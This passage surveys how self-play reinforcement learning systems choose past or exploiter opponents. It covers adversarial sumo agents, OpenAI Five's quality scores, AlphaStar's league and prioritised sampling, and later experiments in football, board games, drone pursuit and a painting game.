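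The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring against the first of three humanoid wrestlers, which fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Gleave and colleagues counted a fall without contact as a loss. The original rules made it a draw, though training penalized the wrestler as much for a draw as for a loss. The adversary won 62% and 45% of games against the other two humanoids, fewer than the best of the ordinary released agents won. It did poorly against all four ants.

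The clearest failure in sumo is a single humanoid, but it was a serious one. Tests against weak opponents would have missed it, because opponents that moved at random or did nothing won less than 1% of games. Gleave and colleagues link the ants' resistance to their receiving less information about an opponent's body, 15 numbers compared with 24 for humanoids. They did not compare values of δ, so the failure shows only that training against random past versions can leave such a weakness.

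### Later uses of the rule

Several later experiments have tried both the latest opponent and random past ones. In *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization*, Zhong, Zhou and Peng (2020) cite earlier evidence from OpenAI's sumo environment that training is more stable against random past opponents than against the latest one. In their own simulated sumo experiments, they compared both rules with a new method that trains several agents at once and matches each with the one that is hardest for it to beat. Agents trained this way did better on average than those trained with the older rules.

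In *RoboStriker*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a humanoid boxer trained against uniformly chosen past opponents won 62% of about 82,000 bouts with one trained only against the latest opponent. Both started from a policy that could already stand and hit a motionless target, so even their earliest opponents were not helpless. The margin is close to that in Bansal's experiment, where the humanoid with δ = 0 beat the one with δ = 1 by 55% to 37%. Yin and colleagues did not test a pool limited to the more recent half, so their result does not show whether discarding early versions still helps when those versions can already fight.

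In a laser-tag game, *Syllabus* (2024) reports no difference between plain, fictitious and prioritised self-play after about 66 million steps. The only test opponent was an agent that moved at random, which is too weak to tell good players apart. The pool of past opponents was also small, because the program saved a version only every 800 updates during the 4,000 updates of training. *Syllabus* suggests that longer training might be needed to show a benefit.

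Hernandez and colleagues varied δ in their ten-round rock-paper-scissors experiments. Sampling opponents from the whole history worked better than sampling from the recent half, as with the ants and unlike the humanoids. They argue that an untrained network probably plays almost at random, which in this game leaves the learner nothing to exploit, so the drawback of training against uninformative early opponents does not always outweigh the benefit of a long memory. They suggested repeating the comparison in simulated sumo, a harder game.

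Warchalski, Radojevic and Milosevic (2020), in *Deep RL Agent for a Real-Time Action Strategy Game*, used the rule with one fixed value, δ = 0.5, and an ensemble of three policies in a commercial card and strategy game. Unlike the sumo experiments, theirs included tests against outside opponents. The best agent won 64.5% of games against a rule-based program, 37.3% against a program that searches ahead, and half of 20 matches against a strong human player. In a further ten matches each against the same person, the agent won six and the search program won five, so the agent's ranking against the search program depended on how they were compared. The researchers also tracked progress against the two programs during training. If they used those results to pick the best agent, its scores against the programs may be slightly too high.

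For the board game Connect4, *BRExIt* (2022) used δ = 0 to prevent forgetting and cycling. Versions saved after 200,000, 400,000 and 600,000 games improved steadily against one another. But against an outside opponent, a search program, the 400,000-game version was no different in strength from one of the other two. Partly for this reason, the paper dropped that version as a test opponent.

In *CompetEvo*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024) returned to sumo and the running game with robots whose bodies evolve along with their tactics. They used δ-uniform sampling to stop one side from getting too far ahead, an imbalance Bansal and colleagues had seen in 2017. When bodies evolve, the choice of δ can affect the builds a robot trains against as well as the tactics. Huang and colleagues compared evolving robots with ones with fixed bodies, but they did not compare different values of δ.

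## OpenAI Five: one game in five against past versions

In the sumo experiments, agents played almost every game against past opponents unless they trained with no history, and the experiments varied how old those opponents were. For OpenAI Five, the program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019, OpenAI's engineers instead kept the share of games against past versions at 20% and used the results of those games to choose which versions the agent played.

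In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy the main building in each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or some 20,000 time steps at which the program picks an action for each hero. OpenAI Five came from a single training run from June 2018 to April 2019, described in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021). The latest version played itself in 80% of its games and a past version in the other 20%, so h was 0.2. The machines running the games fetched new weights about once a minute, so an opponent running the latest version changed during a game, while a past version stayed frozen.

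### Quality scores for past versions

Every 10 iterations, or 320 updates of the network, the training program adds a copy of the current agent to the opponent pool. Each snapshot i has a quality score qᵢ. For a game against the past, the program draws snapshot i with probability

pᵢ = e^(qᵢ) / (e^(q₁) + … + e^(q_N))

where N is the number of snapshots in the pool. A new snapshot starts with the highest score already in the pool. If the current agent loses to a snapshot, no score changes. If it wins, the snapshot's score falls:

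qᵢ ← qᵢ − η / (N · pᵢ), with η = 0.01

Suppose the pool holds three snapshots with scores of −2, −1 and 0.

| Snapshot | Score | Probability | Fall in score if the current agent wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | −2 | 9.0% | 0.037 |
| Middle | −1 | 24.5% | 0.014 |
| Newest | 0 | 66.5% | 0.005 |

If the current agent beats the oldest snapshot, that snapshot's score falls to −2.037 and its probability of being picked falls to 8.7%. The next snapshot to join the pool would start at 0, and the two newest would then each have a 40% chance of being picked.

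Because the rule divides by pᵢ, a rarely drawn snapshot's score falls further after each loss, which makes up for its playing less often. If the current agent's win rate against snapshot i is wᵢ, the snapshot's score falls by an expected pᵢ · wᵢ · η/(N · pᵢ) = η · wᵢ/N per game against the past. Over many games, the score therefore depends on the agent's win rate against the snapshot and hardly at all on how often the snapshot plays.

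In a pool of 100 snapshots, 100,000 games against past versions lower each snapshot's score by about 10 times the agent's win rate against it. When the agent improves fast, it might win 95% of games against an old snapshot and 50% against a recent one. Their scores then fall by 9.5 and 5, and the program ends up drawing the recent one about 90 times as often. When the agent improves slowly and beats the old snapshot only 60% of the time, the drops differ by 1 and the program draws the recent one about 2.7 times as often. Berner and colleagues saw this pattern during early training. At first the program drew mostly recent versions, and later it drew from many more past versions, which they took as a sign that progress had slowed.

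The size of the pool probably explains part of this change. The expected fall in a version's score after each game shrinks as the pool grows, so at the same win rates it takes ten times as many games to separate two scores in a pool of 1,000 as in a pool of 100. The range of versions in use would therefore have widened even if the agent had kept improving at the same pace.

A large pool also makes the rule slow to respond when the agent forgets how to beat an old snapshot. Scores never rise, so an old snapshot becomes more likely to be chosen only when other scores fall faster than its own. By April 2019 the run had passed 220,000 iterations, enough for about 22,000 snapshots. In a pool of 20,000, it would take about 4 million games against past versions for a snapshot the agent could no longer beat to become 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one it beats half the time. At the average training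 pace of 250 years of play a day (OpenAI, 2019), that would take about a week.

OpenAI's engineers changed the network or the game about every two weeks, and they had to convert all the stored snapshots along with the current agent. Berner and colleagues warn that an imperfect conversion would permanently weaken the old versions. Even a perfectly converted snapshot had never trained with the newest items and rules, so it was probably a weaker opponent than when it joined the pool.

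### Strategy collapse

OpenAI (2018) explained early in the run that OpenAI Five played 20% of its games against past versions to avoid "strategy collapse". Berner and colleagues describe this as a form of forgetting, in which the agent loses the ability to play against a wide variety of opponents because it needs only a narrow set of strategies to beat its previous version.

OpenAI did not test whether 20% was the right share, or whether collapse would have happened without it. In a series of smaller training runs, each about a week long, they varied the amount of data per update, its age, the number of heroes and several other settings, but always kept the share of past opponents at 20%. They used the same share for Rerun, a second full-scale agent trained from scratch on the final version of the game. They write that they set many details for historical reasons or after preliminary investigations,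 and do not claim that their settings were optimal. The fighting-game comparison by McDonald and colleagues, where h was either 0 or 0.2, comes closer to a test, though its results were mixed.

The share of games against past versions also cannot explain how OpenAI Five improved, because it stayed at 20%. In August 2018 OpenAI Five lost both its games at The International, the Dota 2 world championship. From October on, it won all 12 of the games against professional teams that Berner and colleagues list. OpenAI attributes the improvement to eight times more training compute. It also reports that the final version won 99.9% of games against the August version. That is a weak test of forgetting, because the August version had very likely been in the pool of past opponents, and the test used the newer version of the game, which favoured the later agent.

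### Four days of public matches

People could beat OpenAI's earlier one-on-one program with tricks. One trick, described in OpenAI's *More on Dota 2*, was to lure the computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, into a long chase around the map until the program's tower fell. To find out whether OpenAI Five had similar weaknesses, the company let anyone play against it for four days in April 2019.

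Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. That figure counts as wins 3,140 games that people abandoned. Without those games, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. OpenAI Five had trained without any human games, so all these teams were held-out opponents, and the result is good evidence that it could handle unfamiliar play by ordinary opponents.

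OpenAI Five's public record of 7,215 wins and 42 losses is weaker evidence about determined opponents. Twenty-nine teams won the 42 games that it lost. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first human win came after 459 games, and that one team won ten. According to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*, that team spread out across the map, avoided team fights, and used invisibility to attack buildings and escape. Its ten wins with this approach were nearly a quarter of OpenAI Five's losses, which suggests a repeatable weakness.

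The weakness fits the way OpenAI Five trained. Berner and colleagues write that it relied heavily on large group battles, and that early in training it fell far behind if the other team avoided them. Its past versions probably fought the same way, so few of its training games would have been against a team that avoided group battles. Playing more games against the same snapshots would not have helped much. Fixed scripts also caused some of the weakness. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, pointed out that training would not change the scripted parts of the program, though he thought it could learn to deal with invisibility.

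Brockman also said that nobody had found the easy exploits that work against scripted programs. But four days of attempts by human players are a much weaker test than the trained adversaries Gleave and colleagues used in sumo, and Berner and colleagues report no such test of OpenAI Five.

The public matches don't show that past opponents made OpenAI Five robust either, because its training also varied the game itself. OpenAI's first one-on-one agent beat scripted programs in March 2017 but got confused against humans. It began to beat humans after the engineers randomized the health, speed and other properties of the units during training. Later, when a test player kept beating it, they increased the randomization and the player started to lose. OpenAI Five used the same randomization and also trained with random heroes and varied items. Nobody has separated the effect of these measures from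 that of the 20% of games against past versions.

### Later systems with a similar split

Splitting games between the newest opponent and older ones has since become common, though the newest opponent is not always the learner's current version. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained a team of ten outfield players for a simulated football game in *TiZero*, citing OpenAI Five's split as a precedent. In *Reproducing AlphaZero on Tablut*, Lees and Matiisen (2026) applied AlphaZero, DeepMind's method of learning board games through self-play and look-ahead search, to an old Nordic board game. Rho and colleagues trained robots with a similar design.

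| System | Newest opponent | Its share of games | How the program picks older versions | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | Current agent | 80% | By quality score | 0.2 |
| TiZero, first step | Last saved snapshot | 80% | With equal probability | 1 |
| TiZero, second step | Last saved snapshot | No fixed share | By the learner's win rate | 1 |
| Rho and colleagues, boxing | Last saved snapshot | 30% | With equal probability | 1 |
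| Rho and colleagues, other games | Last saved snapshot | 60% | With equal probability | 1 |
| Tablut | Current agent | 75% | At random | 0.25 |

TiZero starts with practice scenarios of increasing difficulty and then repeats two steps. In the first, the learner plays the last saved snapshot in 80% of games and older ones in the rest, until it beats the last one more than 80% of the time. In the second, it plays the whole pool under a form of prioritised fictitious self-play, which weights each snapshot by (1 − x)², where x is the learner's win rate against it. A snapshot that the learner beats half the time comes up about six times as often as one it beats 80% of the time. When the learner's average win rate over the pool passes 80%, a snapshot of it joins the pool and the first step begins again. Because new snapshots are added only after a clear gain in skill, the pool should contain fewer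 near-copies than one filled on a fixed schedule.

Lin and colleagues tested the finished football team against six outside opponents, including scripted teams and the winner of a 2020 competition with over 1,000 entries. The team won 85% of its matches and lost 6.5%. In October 2022, it ranked first on a public platform where other developers submit their programs. These are fair tests of the team's strength, but they don't show which part of the training produced it.

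Lin and colleagues compared four ways of choosing opponents in Tic-Tac-Toe and in Connect-Four on a four-by-four board, with three training runs each. The learner played only its newest version, used only the first step, used only the second, or alternated between the two. Alternating gave the best final performance and the fastest learning. Its pool was also the most varied in Tic-Tac-Toe, with a diversity index of 8.11, against 7.19 for the first step alone, 7.15 for the second alone and 6.65 for playing only the newest version. This supports some use of history, but they never tried a split other than 80/20. Both games are also tiny and hide no information from the players, so the result may not carry over to football.

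The pool size K also matters in the rule used by Rho and colleagues, which gives the newest snapshot a share p of games and each older snapshot (1 − p)/(K − 1). At p = 0.6, a single old snapshot gets 40% of games when K is 2 and about 1% by the end of training. The risk of overfitting to one old version is therefore greatest early in training, when the pool is small.

Rho and colleagues write that p was between 0.6 and 0.8 in all their experiments, but in their settings they list 0.6 for three games and 0.3 for boxing. In boxing, they also saved snapshots twice as often, every 1,000 updates, and trained the robots only against their current selves for the first 2,000 updates. This warm-up may have kept the weakest early boxers out of the pool. Rho and colleagues did not train boxers with any other value of p, so the effect of lowering it to 0.3 is unknown.

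Tablut pits 16 attackers against a king and eight defenders on a nine-by-nine board. Lees and Matiisen found that as training went on, their Tablut program got worse against its own earlier versions. To counter this, they first rotated the board at random and doubled the replay buffer, the store of recent positions that the network trains on, from 8 iterations of self-play to 16. A larger buffer lets the network keep learning from positions that older versions reached without playing against those versions. They then also had the program play 25% of its games against random past versions.

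Each addition raised the final Elo rating, and the complete system reached 1235 points above an untrained network. The comparison has one run per set-up and adds past opponents only to a program that already had the other measures, so the effect of past opponents alone is unknown. A bigger problem is that Lees and Matiisen calculated the rating from games against the program's own past versions, the same kind of opponent the complete system had practised against, so the gain could reflect overfitting to them as well as less forgetting.

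Training against past opponents also did not keep the program equally strong as attacker and defender. Until iteration 75 of 100, it won roughly 70% to 80% of its test games against past versions in either role. After that, its win rate rose to 86% as attacker and fell to 52% as defender. Lees and Matiisen suggest that the rules may favour the attacker or defending may be harder to learn, but they did not test which explanation was right.

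## AlphaStar's league of past versions and exploiters

OpenAI Five practised against copies of itself that tended to fight in large groups, and one team that avoided such battles beat it ten times. AlphaStar, which DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) built to play the strategy game StarCraft II, had a second source of opponents. DeepMind trained some agents to be strong and others only to find weaknesses, and it put frozen copies of both into the opponent pool.

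In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and send armies against each other, and a player who loses every building loses the game. Each plays one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units. A game lasts about ten minutes, and players see only what is near their own units. Strategies often form cycles in which each beats the next, and an agent rarely finds a new strategy by chance. An agent that fights well on the ground, for example, does worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it has not learned to use them. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, therefore first trained a network for each race to imitate human players, using 971,000 recorded games, and then started reinforcement learning from these networks.

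### Three roles

DeepMind trained 12 agents at once for 44 days, four for each race. The agents had three different roles, and their frozen copies all went into a single pool called the league, which grew to almost 900 players.

| Role | Agents per race | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins the league | When the agent restarts from the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 1 | 35% current main agents, 50% the whole league, 15% forgotten opponents and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
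| Main exploiter | 1 | Current main agents, or their past versions while it is losing badly | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every copy |
| League exploiter | 2 | The whole league | When it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | After a copy, with probability 25% |

The main agents are the ones DeepMind wanted to make strong. To counter forgetting, they play 15% of their training games against past main agents they can no longer beat and past main exploiters. If there are none of either, those games go to self-play.

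The main exploiter trains only to beat the current main agents. If it wins less than 20% of its games, it spends half its time playing their past versions, which are easier to beat, until it has improved enough to play only the current ones again. League exploiters look for a strategy that beats the entire league. Once an exploiter's frozen copy is in the league, the main agents have to learn to counter its strategy, even if that strategy is easy to counter.

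At the 50,000 steps per second that Vinyals and colleagues report for each learner, 2 billion steps take about 11 hours.

The main agents' historical-opponent ratio is therefore 0.65, or 0.5 when there are no forgotten opponents or past exploiters to play. Neither figure is directly comparable with OpenAI Five's 0.2, because OpenAI Five's frozen opponents were all its own past versions, while a main agent's come from all 12 agents in the league.

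### Prioritised sampling

AlphaStar's agents choose their frozen opponents by prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP). If xᵢ is the learner's win rate against frozen player i, the program picks that player with probability

f(xᵢ) / (f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ))

where f is one of two weighting functions. The default, f(x) = (1 − x)^p, favours opponents that the learner loses to, and a larger p concentrates the games on the hardest of them. The alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours evenly matched opponents, and Vinyals and colleagues use it for main exploiters and for main agents that are struggling.

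Suppose the pool holds three snapshots, A, B and C, and the learner beats them in 90%, 50% and 20% of games.

| Weight | A (90%) | B (50%) | C (20%) | Learner's average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% | 53% |
| (1 − x)^(1/2) | 16% | 37% | 47% | 43% |
| 1 − x | 7% | 36% | 57% | 36% |
| (1 − x)² | 1% | 28% | 71% | 29% |
| x(1 − x) | 18% | 50% | 32% | 48% |

The shares change with the learner's win rates. Under (1 − x)², if the learner improves against C until it wins 60% of those games, C's share falls from 71% to 38% and B's rises from 28% to 60%. If instead it forgets how to beat A and its win rate against A drops from 90% to 40%, A's share rises from 1% to 29%. OpenAI Five's quality scores can only fall, so a snapshot the learner had forgotten how to beat would have taken far longer to regain its share of games.

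This quick response depends on up-to-date win rates, but a snapshot that plays only 1% of the games produces few results for updating them. DeepMind ran separate games just to measure win rates between players in the league. McDonald and colleagues do the same for their fighting game.

Prioritised weights matter most when a pool contains a rare but effective counter-strategy. Suppose a learner beats 99 of 100 frozen players in 90% of games and always loses to the last. With equal weights, that last player gets 1% of the games, so always losing to it barely lowers the learner's average result. With weights of (1 − x)², where x is the learner's win rate against each player, the last player gets about half of the games. Vinyals and colleagues describe the rule as a smooth approximation to maximising the worst result instead of the average.

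### What the ablations show about the ratio

Vinyals and colleagues compared four ways of choosing opponents in a simpler setting, with one map, Protoss against Protoss, main agents only, and training limited to 10 billion steps. They rated each method's agent by Elo against a fixed set of test agents, using 11,000 games per rating. To measure forgetting, they recorded the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

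| Method | h | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0 | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half PFSP | 0.5 | 1,540 | 71% |
| PFSP | 1 | 1,273 | 70% |
| Fictitious self-play (equal weights) | 1 | 1,143 | 69% |

Replacing half of the self-play games with PFSP raised the lowest win rate against past versions from 46% to 71%, but raised the Elo rating by only 21 points. The paper's Elo formula uses e where the chess formula uses 10, so a given lead implies a lower win rate than in chess, and 21 points corresponds to winning about 51% of games. Replacing the other half as well lowered the rating by 267 points, equivalent to winning only about a third of games against the mixed method, and did not further improve the lowest win rate against past versions. PFSP was rated 130 points higher than sampling past versions with equal weights, but their lowest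 win rates against past versions were nearly the same.

An even split therefore did better than either extreme, but the comparison includes only three values of h, so it is unclear whether 0.2 would have prevented forgetting as well as 0.5 did, or whether the rating starts to fall at 0.6 or at 0.9. It also has no run with equal weights in half the games, so it is unclear how much of the mixed method's success depended on prioritised weights.

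The short runs may have put frozen opponents at a disadvantage. Ten billion steps take about two days at DeepMind's training speed, roughly 5% of the full run. If the program saved snapshots at the usual interval, each agent would have had only about five by the end. Fictitious self-play is inherently slow, and its averages might have caught up in a longer run.

Self-play may also have looked better here than it would elsewhere, because the copy of itself that an AlphaStar agent faced did not always play the same way. During reinforcement learning, the program draws an opening and a set of units from human games and rewards main agents for following them. It also penalises agents whose choices stray too far from the imitation network's. In a separate test, the drawn strategies added 140 Elo points and the penalty added 380, so human data supplied much of the variety that past opponents are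 meant to provide in other systems.

The past versions in the last column are old training opponents, while the Elo ratings are based on test agents from other training runs. The test agents included 17 trained to follow particular strategies, such as an early attack with gun towers, and the first 20 main agents and first 20 league exploiters from the full Protoss league. The agents being compared had not played against these test agents, although both groups learned from the same human games.

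### Adding exploiters

In the same setting, Vinyals and colleagues then added the other two roles. The main agent's rating rose from 1,540 to 1,693 with main exploiters, and to 1,824 with both main and league exploiters. By the paper's formula, this 284-point gain means that the agent from the full league would win about two thirds of its games against the one trained without exploiters. They also compared whole leagues, representing each by the mixture of its players that the other could exploit least. The score rose from 6% to 35% with main exploiters, and to 62% with both types.

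Changing the kind of frozen opponent brought over ten times the rating gain of moving h from 0 to 0.5. Two features of the test may have exaggerated this gain. The test set includes league exploiters from the full system, so agents that trained with league exploiters had already faced similar opponents. Each exploiter also plays its own games on its own hardware, so the larger leagues probably used more computation in total.

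The main agents in the full league also offered one another little variety. Vinyals and colleagues counted the cycles of three players in which each beats the next at least 70% of the time. About 3 million cycles included an exploiter, and only about 200 consisted of main agents alone. Exploiters were the majority of players, but that explains only part of the gap. Even if main agents were a quarter of the league, groups of three with an exploiter would outnumber groups without one by about 63 to 1, whereas the cycles differ by about 15,000 to 1. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, which is a good sign for their progress but also means that a pool of main agents alone would have contained few strategies that were hard for the newest one to beat.

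Over the 44 days, the main agents beat a growing share of the 17 held-out strategies. They had not played these opponents before, but they may have known the strategies because they also practised openings from human games. The main exploiters did worse over the same period, which Vinyals and colleagues take as further evidence that the main agents had become harder to exploit. The decline could also have happened because a main exploiter restarts from the imitation network and has at most 4 billion steps to catch up with an agent that has never stopped learning. It would then do worse as the main agents improved, even if the main agents still had weaknesses.

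The final agents played 90 games on the game's public matchmaking service, won 61, and were rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. They played under anonymous accounts, and DeepMind stopped an earlier round of tests after people recognised the program. Vinyals and colleagues say that games played under these conditions do not directly measure how exploitable the agents are under repeated play.

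### Games shaped like spinning tops

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) offers a theory of why snapshots of a single agent make a pool with little variety. It compares a game to a spinning top standing on its point, where height represents skill and width represents how many styles of play beat one another in cycles at that level. The top is narrow at both ends because there are few ways to play terribly or excellently. In the middle, many styles are similar in strength, and a player can get better at beating one while getting worse against another.

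Suppose strategies can be divided into layers, so that every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, and the opponent pool contains every strategy in one layer. If the learner finds a strategy that beats the whole pool, that strategy cannot belong to a lower layer, because it would lose to the pool. It cannot belong to the same layer either, because it would then be in the pool and could only draw against its own copy. So it must belong to a higher layer, which means the learner has made progress instead of moving around a cycle.

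Real games rarely divide so neatly, so Czarnecki and colleagues prove a similar result for groups that can be computed from a table of match outcomes. The first group consists of the strategies used in the game's equilibrium. The second consists of those used in the equilibrium of the game that remains after the first group is removed, and so on.

A game with two skill levels, novice and expert, and three styles at each (rock, paper and scissors) shows how a learner can do well on average against an incomplete pool without leaving the novice level. Every expert beats every novice, and players at the same level follow the usual rules. If the pool contains all three novices, only an expert can beat all of them. If it contains only novice rock and novice scissors, novice rock beats scissors and draws with rock. If it contains only novice rock, novice paper wins every game.

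An agent's snapshots come closest to the last case. The agent usually has one main style at each stage, and by the time it changes style it may also have become stronger. Its pool then holds one or two styles from each of many skill levels, whereas the theorem requires every style from a single level. Raising h gives the learner more games against this pool but adds no styles to it.

Prioritised weights do not add new styles either, since they only redistribute games among the styles already in the pool. They can make training less varied when the pool contains near-copies. If snapshot C in the earlier example had four near-copies with the same win rate, the five snapshots would together take 92% of the games under (1 − x)², compared with 71% for C alone.

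Czarnecki and colleagues describe exploiters as a way to widen the pool's coverage. AlphaStar's restarts help with this because each new exploiter begins with the varied play of the imitation network instead of the habits of the current main agent. The exploiters went through different unit mixes quickly during training, while the main agents' mixes changed more slowly.

The theorem gives a sufficient condition for progress, but a learner with an incomplete pool can still improve. It also assumes that the learner can find a strategy that beats everyone in the pool whenever one exists, which reinforcement learning does not guarantee. Czarnecki and colleagues also simulated training with populations of different sizes and found that the number of opponents a learner needs to keep improving depends on how wide the game is at the learner's level.

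A useful exploiter must also be about as strong as the main agent, since an original strategy doesn't help a player too weak to win with it. *TStarBot-X* (2020), an attempt to reproduce AlphaStar's league with less hardware, ran into this problem. Matching DeepMind's number of training steps would have made each exploiter's training period last more than ten days, leaving the league with too few players. With shorter periods, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent, and they fell further behind as training went on.

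### PFSP without a league: three tests from 2026

Many later projects use AlphaStar's sampling rule without its exploiters, choosing opponents from snapshots of a single agent, or of one agent per side. Three studies from 2026 did this with very different shares of games against the newest opponent.

| Study | Share against the current or newest opponent | PFSP weight | Frozen pool |
|---|---|---|---|
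| McDonald and colleagues, fighting game | 80% current agent | (1 − x)^(1/2) | Up to 16 snapshots of one agent |
| *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* | 50% newest snapshot | (1 − x)² | All saved snapshots of the other side |
| Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgilePE*, drone pursuit | No fixed share | 1 − x, with 10% of games spread evenly | All saved snapshots of the other side |

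In the fighting game, where snapshots had helped in direct matches but not significantly against dedicated adversaries, the sampling weights favored harder opponents only mildly. A snapshot that the agent beat half the time came up 1.6 times as often as one it beat 80% of the time, compared with about six times under (1 − x)². The one significant difference McDonald and colleagues found in their tests with adversaries was that agents trained with snapshots held out better than those trained by EMAgnet, which pulls the agent toward a running average of its own past network weights instead of having it play past versions. In direct matches, EMAgnet had beaten both methods without snapshots.

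The same study has an example of a style missing from the pool. The game has a powerful directional attack that requires holding the attack button for 15 steps in a row and then releasing it with a direction. Random button presses would produce this sequence about 0.001% of the time. The agents trained with snapshots almost never used the attack, so playing against their past versions could not train them to defend against it, however those versions were weighted. Agents trained by one of the methods without snapshots learned the attack for a while and then dropped it. Snapshots from that period would have kept the attack in the pool, but nobody ran that method with snapshots.

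Tang and colleagues come closest to repeating DeepMind's comparison. In their game, a pursuing drone tries to keep an evading drone in its field of view. They compared self-play, in which both sides learn from the same games, with training only against frozen opponents, chosen either with equal weights or by PFSP. Each role received the same amount of experience under all three methods. Self-play gave the best average result for both roles against the learned opponents. Pursuers trained with PFSP did better than those trained with equal weights against every group of learned evaders, but the ranking of the evaders depended on which pursuer they faced.

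Self-play nevertheless showed signs of forgetting. A fixed scripted pursuer kept the self-play evaders in view 4% of the time after 2,000 and 5,000 updates, but 12% at the end of training. Pursuers did best against the evader from update 10,000 when they were also at update 10,000, keeping it in view 73% and 71% of the time in two runs. By the end of training, those rates had fallen to 54% and 43%. Over the same period, the pursuers' rates against their current training partners rose to 91% and 79%, so a researcher watching only the training games would have seen steady improvement.

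Evaders trained against past versions did better than the self-play evaders against the scripted pursuer. They may have already met that pursuer, because all three methods began with a warm-up in which the first agent trained against a rule-based opponent. If it was the same program, the result shows that a frozen pool helped the evaders retain what they learned in the warm-up, not that they could handle unfamiliar opponents. Tang and colleagues did only two training runs per method for this comparison, too few to be confident about small differences.

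Giving each role equal experience also hides a difference in how much simulation the methods need. Both players learn from a self-play game, but only one learns from a game against a frozen opponent, so Tang and colleagues needed twice as many simulated arenas for the methods with frozen opponents. If a share h of games is against frozen opponents and both sides of a self-play game supply training data, the average game supplies data for 2 − h players. That is 10% less data than pure self-play at h = 0.2 and 50% less at h = 1. Where simulation takes most of the compute, this favors a low h even when games against past opponents are as useful for learning as games against current ones.

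The drone-interception study, which reached a different conclusion about historical opponents, trains three drones carrying nets to chase a fourth. Each side learns in turn against frozen versions of the other, so h is, strictly speaking, always 1. Because drones can also crash, the PFSP formula uses a score instead of a win rate. The pursuers score 1 if the evader crashes on its own, 0 if they crash or it escapes, and more for a quick catch than a slow one. When the learner's score against the whole pool passes a threshold, the program saves a snapshot and the other side starts learning. The learner plays half its games against the newest snapshot and half against opponents chosen from the pool by PFSP.

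The study compared these agents with a second group that faced only the newest opponent and a third that trained against one scripted opponent. Each pairing played 10,000 games. The table gives the share of games in which the pursuers caught the evader.

| Training of the pursuers | Scripted evader | Evader trained against the newest opponent only | Evader trained with PFSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted evader only | 65% | 23% | 4% |
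| Newest opponent only | 69% | 51% | 23% |
| Half newest, half PFSP | 88% | 93% | 88% |

The middle column is the best evidence in the study. The pursuers trained with PFSP had never met that evader, yet they caught it almost twice as often as pursuers that had trained against its earlier versions. Pursuers trained against one scripted opponent did reasonably well against it but very poorly against a capable opponent they had not met. Those that faced only the newest opponent in training fell in between. The study suggests that overfitting to the newest opponent did less damage because three pursuers left the single evader little room to escape.

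The number of games makes these rates precise for the agents tested, but another training run might produce different agents. The way pursuers controlled their drones also mattered. Pursuers trained with the same PFSP rule, but choosing a velocity instead of directly commanding thrust and rotation, caught the PFSP evader in only 18% of games, fewer than the pursuers trained against only the newest opponent.

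The two drone studies reached different conclusions about whether historical opponents help, but they tested different things. Tang and colleagues compared training only against the current opponent with training only against frozen ones. If their six snapshots were weighted equally, the newest would get only a sixth of the games. The interception study kept half the games on the newest opponent and changed the other half. DeepMind's ablation included both comparisons, and its results are consistent with both studies. Training only against past versions produced a weaker agent than self-play, while an even mixture of the two did at least as well as self-play, with much less forgetting.

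## A painting game, badminton and Big 2: three experiments of 2026

Three more experiments from 2026, each by a single researcher, are as hard to compare as the two drone studies because each used a different mixture of opponents. In a painting game, an agent that trained only against its current opponent became worse than a player that moves at random. In badminton, agents stopped improving when they trained only against recent snapshots, but kept improving when the pool also included older ones. In the card game Big 2, agents that trained against their current selves did better than those that trained against snapshots.

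### The collapse in the painting game

*Territory Paint Wars* describes a game for two agents, Pink and Green, on a ten-by-ten grid. An agent paints each tile it moves onto. At each of 250 time steps, it either moves or locks the tile it is on, which stops the other agent from repainting it. The agent with more tiles at the end wins. Pink and Green are not strictly copies of each other because they have separate networks, but they learn at the same time from the same games.

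Pink beat a random player in 73.5% of test games after 8,000 training games, but in only 21.6% after 12,000. In between, its win rate against Green stayed near 50%. The study calls this competitive overfitting, in which two agents adapt so closely to each other that they stay evenly matched while getting worse against everyone else.

The researcher then trained new agents with a random player taking Green's place in 20% of games. Over ten runs with different random seeds, Pink won an average of 77.1% of its test games after 12,000 training games, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points. Pink won 55.7% in the weakest run and 93.9% in the strongest.

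However, the random player was both the added training opponent and the test opponent. Each of the ten agents had played about 2,400 training games against it, so their results don't show how they would do against an unfamiliar opponent. Only the agent that collapsed was tested against the random player without having trained against it. The two set-ups differ in the share of games against an outside opponent, but the historical-opponent ratio h is 0 in both because the random player is not a past version of Pink or Green. The study presents training against a random player as a lighter alternative to storing snapshots, but it did not train any agents against snapshots for comparison.

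The collapse comes from a single run. The study's significance test treats that run's 21.6% as an exact figure for training without the random player, though another run might have given a different one. The 55-point gap is more than four times the standard deviation of the ten runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation if runs without the random player vary about as much, but nobody has measured how much they vary. At 8,000 games, the agent that later collapsed was well within the range of the ten.

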